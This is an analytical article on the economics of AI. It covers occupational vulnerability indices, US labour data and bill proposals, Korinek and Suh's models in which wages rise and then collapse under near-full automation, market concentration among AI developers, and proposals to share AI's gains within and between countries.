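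Another problem is that the evidence comes from ordinary layoffs, in which one employer cuts jobs and similar jobs survive elsewhere. But AI could affect many related occupations at once. For example, a web designer's skills probably transfer best to jobs such as web development and software testing, which have exposure scores of 64% and 60%. The index counts similar jobs in a worker's favour even if AI threatens them too, except where the official growth projections already account for that threat.

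Manning and Aguirre accept that patterns from past job losses may not hold if AI changes the whole economy. For example, if enough displaced clerks moved into child care, where exposure to AI is low, finding work there would become harder for everyone. Manning and colleagues add that the index is probably most informative when layoffs are fairly isolated. The index is therefore better evidence about who is badly placed than about who is safe, because having few savings is a disadvantage in any kind of layoff, but transferable skills help only while other employers want them.

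### Proposals for the Department of Labor

Manning was already using an early version of the index for policy advice in March 2025. In *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (2025), his response to the US government's call for ideas on AI policy, he proposed tracking AI use, hiring and job losses in the most vulnerable occupations, partly to check whether predictions about them come true. He also wanted quarterly figures on which occupations people move between, which would test the index directly by showing where former secretaries find work. The response gave his own views, not GovAI's.

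The government's AI Action Plan later told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. In December 2025 GovAI suggested four tasks for it:

- get AI developers to share anonymised data on how people use their models;
- get payroll and hiring companies, such as ADP and LinkedIn, to share data on jobs and wages;
- add questions about AI to the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey on employment, and to surveys of businesses;
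- ask a small committee of independent economists to analyse the results and publish regular forecasts.

The main benefit of linking these sources would be that researchers could see whether hiring falls in an occupation after its workers start using AI. The developers' data would be the weakest part, because the companies usually don't know a user's job. Survey answers also depend on how broad the question is. Palagashvili (2026) notes in *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau broadened its question.

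In late April 2026, the department said the hub would open to the public within months, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). It described a portal combining government and private data, close to what GovAI had suggested.

### Six bills in Congress

GovAI's June 2026 brief on Congress, by Mittal and Manning, covers six bills:

- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.
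- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add AI questions to federal surveys and require the department to run a research hub. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) adds that employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.
- The *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* would pay for technology education and for training in the industries that AI affects most.
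- The AI Workforce Training Act would give employers a tax credit for teaching their staff to use AI, as Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill looks to prepare workforce for AI future* reports.
- The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026 is, as its title suggests, also about preparing workers.
- The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* would create a commission from both parties and both chambers to recommend policies.

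None of the six bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The PREPARE Act came up at a Senate subcommittee hearing in July, and House members introduced versions of the Clarity Act and the commission bill during the year. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

New York's experience supports the brief's doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The state added a question about AI to its mandatory layoff notices in 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer cited AI in a notice in the following year. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts with AI as a stated reason in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. The two counts cover different areas and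 kinds of announcement, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on both. Companies may want investors to think they are replacing staff with AI, but may be less willing to say so on a government form.

Even if companies reported honestly, their notices would miss part of the effect, because companies don't file notices about jobs they never advertised. Palagashvili told the senators that the data on young workers fit slower hiring better than layoffs. She recommends linking business surveys to employment records, so that researchers can compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. This would be better evidence than employers' own explanations, although firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways.

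Training has limits besides slow expansion, the concern raised in the brief. A tax credit for employers does little for people who have already lost their jobs. Programmes for a few hard-hit regions might suit a wave of factory closures, but they would miss most vulnerable workers, who live almost everywhere.

There is a case for waiting, however, because Palagashvili finds no broad job losses from AI so far and cites a survey in which about 95% of firms using AI reported no change in total employment. GovAI accepts that overreacting could waste money. This makes support that expands only when needed more attractive than a large training programme now. Manning's 2025 response suggested such a scheme, modelled partly on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Manning and colleagues suggest that adaptive capacity scores could help decide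 who qualifies. That would be simpler than proving that AI caused each layoff, but it would exclude a web designer with no savings and include a wealthy secretary.

Newer bills fill some of the gaps the brief found, particularly the lack of stronger unemployment insurance and of support that grows with the problem. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed paying unemployment benefits for up to 52 weeks, twice as long as now, whenever joblessness rises sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. This trigger avoids the attribution problem because nobody has to show that AI caused the job losses, but it could miss a shock limited to a few occupations. If a tenth of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers lost their jobs, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points.

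A month earlier, Senator Mark Kelly had proposed a federal trust fund for workers and communities, with contributions from the companies that benefit most from AI. His press release, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), also mentions support for jobseekers. The brief's other request, for plans for a drastic change in the labour market, is harder to meet. The proposed commission could work on such plans, but Congress would still have to act on its recommendations. Longer benefits would not be enough after such a change, because they are meant for people who can expect to find another job.

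## Transformative AI: wages, market power and sharing the gains

Korinek has studied what would happen to wages if machines could do nearly all work. In his models, wages can keep rising as automation spreads and then fall sharply. The harm to people would depend on who owns the machines.

### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh model progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do. They divide work into much smaller tasks than O*NET does, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Automation starts with the simplest tasks and works upwards. At any time, machines or people can do the tasks below a certain level of complexity,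 and only people can do the rest.

The economy needs all of these tasks, and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. Suppose there are ten units of capital for every worker, and one unit does as much in an automated task as a worker would. When machines can do half the tasks, each automated task gets ten times as much capital as each human task gets labour. Labour is the bottleneck, so wages are high. When machines can do 80% of tasks, the ratio is only 2.5, because the same capital is spread over more tasks and the same workers over fewer. At about 91% it reaches 1. After that, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and they can't earn more than a machine would for the same work.

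In Korinek and Suh's calculation for this case, wages rise to almost seven times their starting level by the time machines can do about 83% of tasks. They then fall by 85%, back to where they would be with no automation.

A larger stock of machines postpones the fall in wages. With 100 units of capital per worker, labour would stay scarce until machines could do 99% of tasks. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek calls this a race between automation, which tends to pull wages down, and capital accumulation, which raises them.

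If there are always some harder tasks left for people, the result depends on the speed of automation. Korinek and Suh derive a formula for long-run wage growth, and with the values from their simulations it gives these results:

| Share of the remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

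The first row is close to what rich countries have experienced over the past century. Faster automation raises wages as long as the economy can build machines quickly enough to use it. Above 9% a year, a shortage of capital holds wages back.

The outlook for wages is worse if human tasks have a maximum complexity. Once machines reach it, wages collapse no matter how much people save. With the values used in the simulations, wages end up almost two thirds below their starting level. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, a range they took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the slower case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years. Output eventually grows by 18% a year. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones.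 Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year.

The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether people ever run out of tasks that machines can't do. Korinek and Suh point out that the human brain has finite computing capacity, which is a good reason to expect a limit to the tasks people can do but doesn't show when machines will reach it. They think new kinds of jobs would not help, because a job such as prompt engineering only recombines small tasks that people have always done. But society may allow only people to do some jobs, such as priest or judge. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing, although nobody knows how much of this work people would pay for.

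### How far the models agree

The collapse is only one of the possibilities in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a survey that Trammell and Korinek revised in 2025. If capital can readily replace labour throughout production, nearly all the models they review predict much faster growth and a labour share that falls towards zero. The models' wage predictions differ, because a small share of a huge output can still be a large amount. For example, if labour's share falls from 60% to 6% while output grows twentyfold, total wages double.

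Wages generally grow fast if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, because plentiful capital then makes human work more valuable. They stagnate if machines are perfect substitutes, and may fall towards zero if land or minerals also limit production. Korinek and Suh similarly found that when a fixed resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation continues at its usual pace. This may be too pessimistic, since Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' current share of income below 5% and see no appreciable rise.

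They also have doubts about the size of the collapse. They consider the early rise in wages robust, but existing data can't show how productive people will be relative to machines after full automation. The same data fit models with very different final wages, so the fall of two thirds is not a forecast.

Korinek and Suh's paper lists affiliations with GovAI, the University of Virginia and Brookings. The revised survey does not list a GovAI affiliation, although GovAI includes an earlier version among its research.

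In Korinek and Suh's main model, a single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even when its wages collapse. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and many own almost none.

### Concentration among AI developers

A few AI companies could receive a large share of capital income. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), which also lists a GovAI affiliation, Korinek and Jai Vipra explain why the market for large AI models may become concentrated. These models are expensive to train but cheap to run. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and spending on computing for the leading models had roughly tripled every year.

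Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per unit of use. The average cost per unit is $1 plus $1 billion divided by the number of units sold. A developer that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $11, and one that sells a billion has an average cost of $2. At a price of $3, the larger developer makes a profit of $1 billion, while the smaller one loses $8 on every unit.

The market could therefore tip, leaving one or a few firms with most of it, as happened with many digital platforms. Customers' reluctance to switch and the data collected from them would strengthen the leader. Korinek and Vipra add that a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster and may pull further ahead each time, an advantage the platforms didn't have.

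Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production, such as chips, cloud computing, AI models and office software. Such a company could cut off its rivals' access to chips or customers, though it could also charge less, because separate companies would each add their own profit margin. They recommend close scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, more data sharing, and common technical standards that make it easier to switch providers. But they accept that competition can conflict with safety, since developers racing each other may skip precautions and freely available models may spread dangerous capabilities.

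Their own evidence showed fierce competition. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and users preferred the top model to the runner-up only about 52% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 18 months. Concentration was clearest in chips, where Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

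The market for models had still not tipped toward monopoly by late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sold models near the frontier, and Chinese developers released models that anyone could download and that were only months behind. High training costs have evidently not been enough to create a monopoly while investors fund several rivals and demand grows. This doesn't refute Korinek and Vipra, because digital platforms also competed at a loss for years before most of them failed. But it makes concentration a risk to watch for when planning for transformative AI, rather than something to assume. Competition wouldn't prevent a collapse in wages, because it would make AI cheaper for all customers, including employers who use it to replace people.

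### Gaps between workers, and between workers and owners

In a 2024 Brookings commentary, *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, Manning describes two ways AI could increase inequality. In the near term it could help well-paid office workers more than people in manual and in-person jobs. Later it could shift income from workers to the owners of capital.

AI could widen the pay gap between lawyers and cleaners while narrowing the gap among lawyers. Several studies have found that AI helps the least skilled workers most, but they compare people in the same job. In one of them, an AI tool raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14% on average, and by much more among novices. Across the whole economy, though, exposure to AI is highest at salaries of around $90,000.

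The novices' advantage may not last. If AI learns to handle most customers on its own, a company may keep only a few people to supervise it and deal with unusual cases, and Manning doubts that the company would choose the least experienced. The exposure to AI that makes workers more productive now could therefore lead to them losing their jobs later.

It isn't clear that AI has started to move income towards capital. Labour's share of US income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Fortune, 2026). But according to Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Long argues that governments should not change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. Today's data are compatible with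 that view, but they are weak evidence about transformative AI, because wages in Korinek and Suh's simulations also hold up until shortly before they collapse.

### Spreading ownership early

If income does move to capital, governments could tax the owners afterwards or spread ownership beforehand. An early GovAI proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), would have AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits they make from transformative AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

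Saffron Huang, who co-founded that project and works at Anthropic, makes a similar case with Manning in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They argue for predistribution, which means spreading skills, capital and other sources of income widely beforehand, so that the market produces less inequality. In their view, governments should act before wealth becomes highly concentrated, because very rich owners can use their power to escape later taxation, especially once companies no longer need workers and governments no longer depend on taxes from wages. They also argue that ownership gives people a lasting stake in the economy, while a basic income leaves them dependent on payments that a government could reduce.

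They propose three kinds of policy:

- investing in people, for example through AI training and better education and healthcare;
- investing in productive capital, such as electricity, internet access and a basic allowance of computing power for everyone;
- financial instruments, such as a national fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens.

Norway's oil fund, one of their models, supports early action but weakens the premise about taxation. The government asserted its rights when companies began to find oil in the North Sea in the 1960s. But the fund depends on a 78% tax on oil, which shows that a government can tax a very profitable industry heavily. AI companies may be harder to tax because they can move profits and data centres abroad, while oil fields are fixed in place. The premise is therefore plausible for AI, but the historical examples don't establish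 it.

Acting early is also difficult, because companies would resist handing over shares, just as they would resist a tax, and a government would have to spend money before it knew whether AI would be transformative. A fund that bought shares in many industries at market prices would largely avoid these problems. If AI turned out not to be transformative, the public would still own shares in a range of ordinary businesses.

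It is also unclear how much safer ownership is than a tax. Suppose AI companies make $2 trillion a year in profit and pay it all out, in a country of 100 million adults. A public fund with a tenth of the shares could pay each adult $2,000 a year, and a 10% tax on the profits would raise the same amount. The advantage of ownership is therefore political, and depends on whether a later government would find it harder to take away the shares than to repeal the tax. Shares in people's own names are probably safer from governments than a state fund, but poor households may have to sell them. The stake would also have to be very large, since $2,000 a year doesn't replace a wage.

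Training is the weakest of the three kinds of policy in this scenario, because skills lose their value when labour does. Huang and Manning reply that people who no longer work could still own AI assets or have AI work for them. This is a good defence of shares and computing power, but not of training, which would mainly help in the years before machines can do most jobs.

Some economists hold that taxes and cash transfers reduce inequality with less distortion of the economy than giving the public shares in companies. Huang and Manning suggest, for example, that a trucking company might give up shares in return for approval of its driverless lorries. Such a deal could delay useful technology or favour companies that are good at bargaining, while a general tax on profits would treat all companies alike. But a tax is better only if the government can still collect it. If the owners of AI become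 too powerful, rejecting an imperfect policy now may mean almost no redistribution later. The objection is also weaker for a fund that buys shares, which distorts the economy little beyond the effect of the taxes that pay for it. Since Huang and Manning accept that some redistribution may also be necessary, their argument is best read as a case for starting a broad public fund early while keeping the power to tax.

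### Sharing the gains between countries

A national fund would do little for people in countries too poor to buy many shares. Those countries might also lose the chance to grow by exporting goods made with cheap labour. In the GovAI report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues examine how governments and companies could give other countries more of AI's benefits.

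They find three motives for sharing the gains from AI. The first is to speed up economic growth in poorer countries, and the second is to let those countries develop their own AI instead of depending on foreign systems. The third is that leading AI countries may want allies, export markets or support for safety rules. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that sharing could make an AI race less dangerous because countries would expect to lose less if they came second.

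The methods suit different motives:

| What to share | Examples | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, technical training | Countries can develop their own systems | Each resource is of limited use without the others |
| Access to AI systems | Subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries | Recipients avoid the cost of development | Many people lack reliable electricity or internet |
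| Money | Foreign aid, a global fund, company donations | Recipients can choose what to spend it on | Companies and governments have little incentive to pay |

Price is a barrier to access. In January 2025, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Lower prices there would help, but customers in rich countries could pretend to be elsewhere to get the discount.

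Dennis and colleagues identify five obstacles to sharing AI's gains. One is that sharing may be unnecessary, because AI is already spreading through the market, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open models. Another is that it may be politically unrealistic, because in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. A third is that companies' promises may not last. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, similar in spirit to the Windfall Clause, but was reportedly planning to abandon it by early 2025.

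The other three obstacles concern security and power. Wider access could help people misuse AI or bring more developers into an unsafe race. Rivalry between the United States and China makes both less willing to share what they consider strategic assets. And a country that relies on another's chips or models may have to accept the supplier's political demands, even if the aim was to make it more independent.

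Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, while governments discuss larger schemes. These measures would be useful even if AI did not prove transformative. But if wages collapsed, internet access and cheap AI would not replace the lost income. People in poor countries would need a share of the money, and companies and rich countries have less reason to offer that than any other form of sharing.
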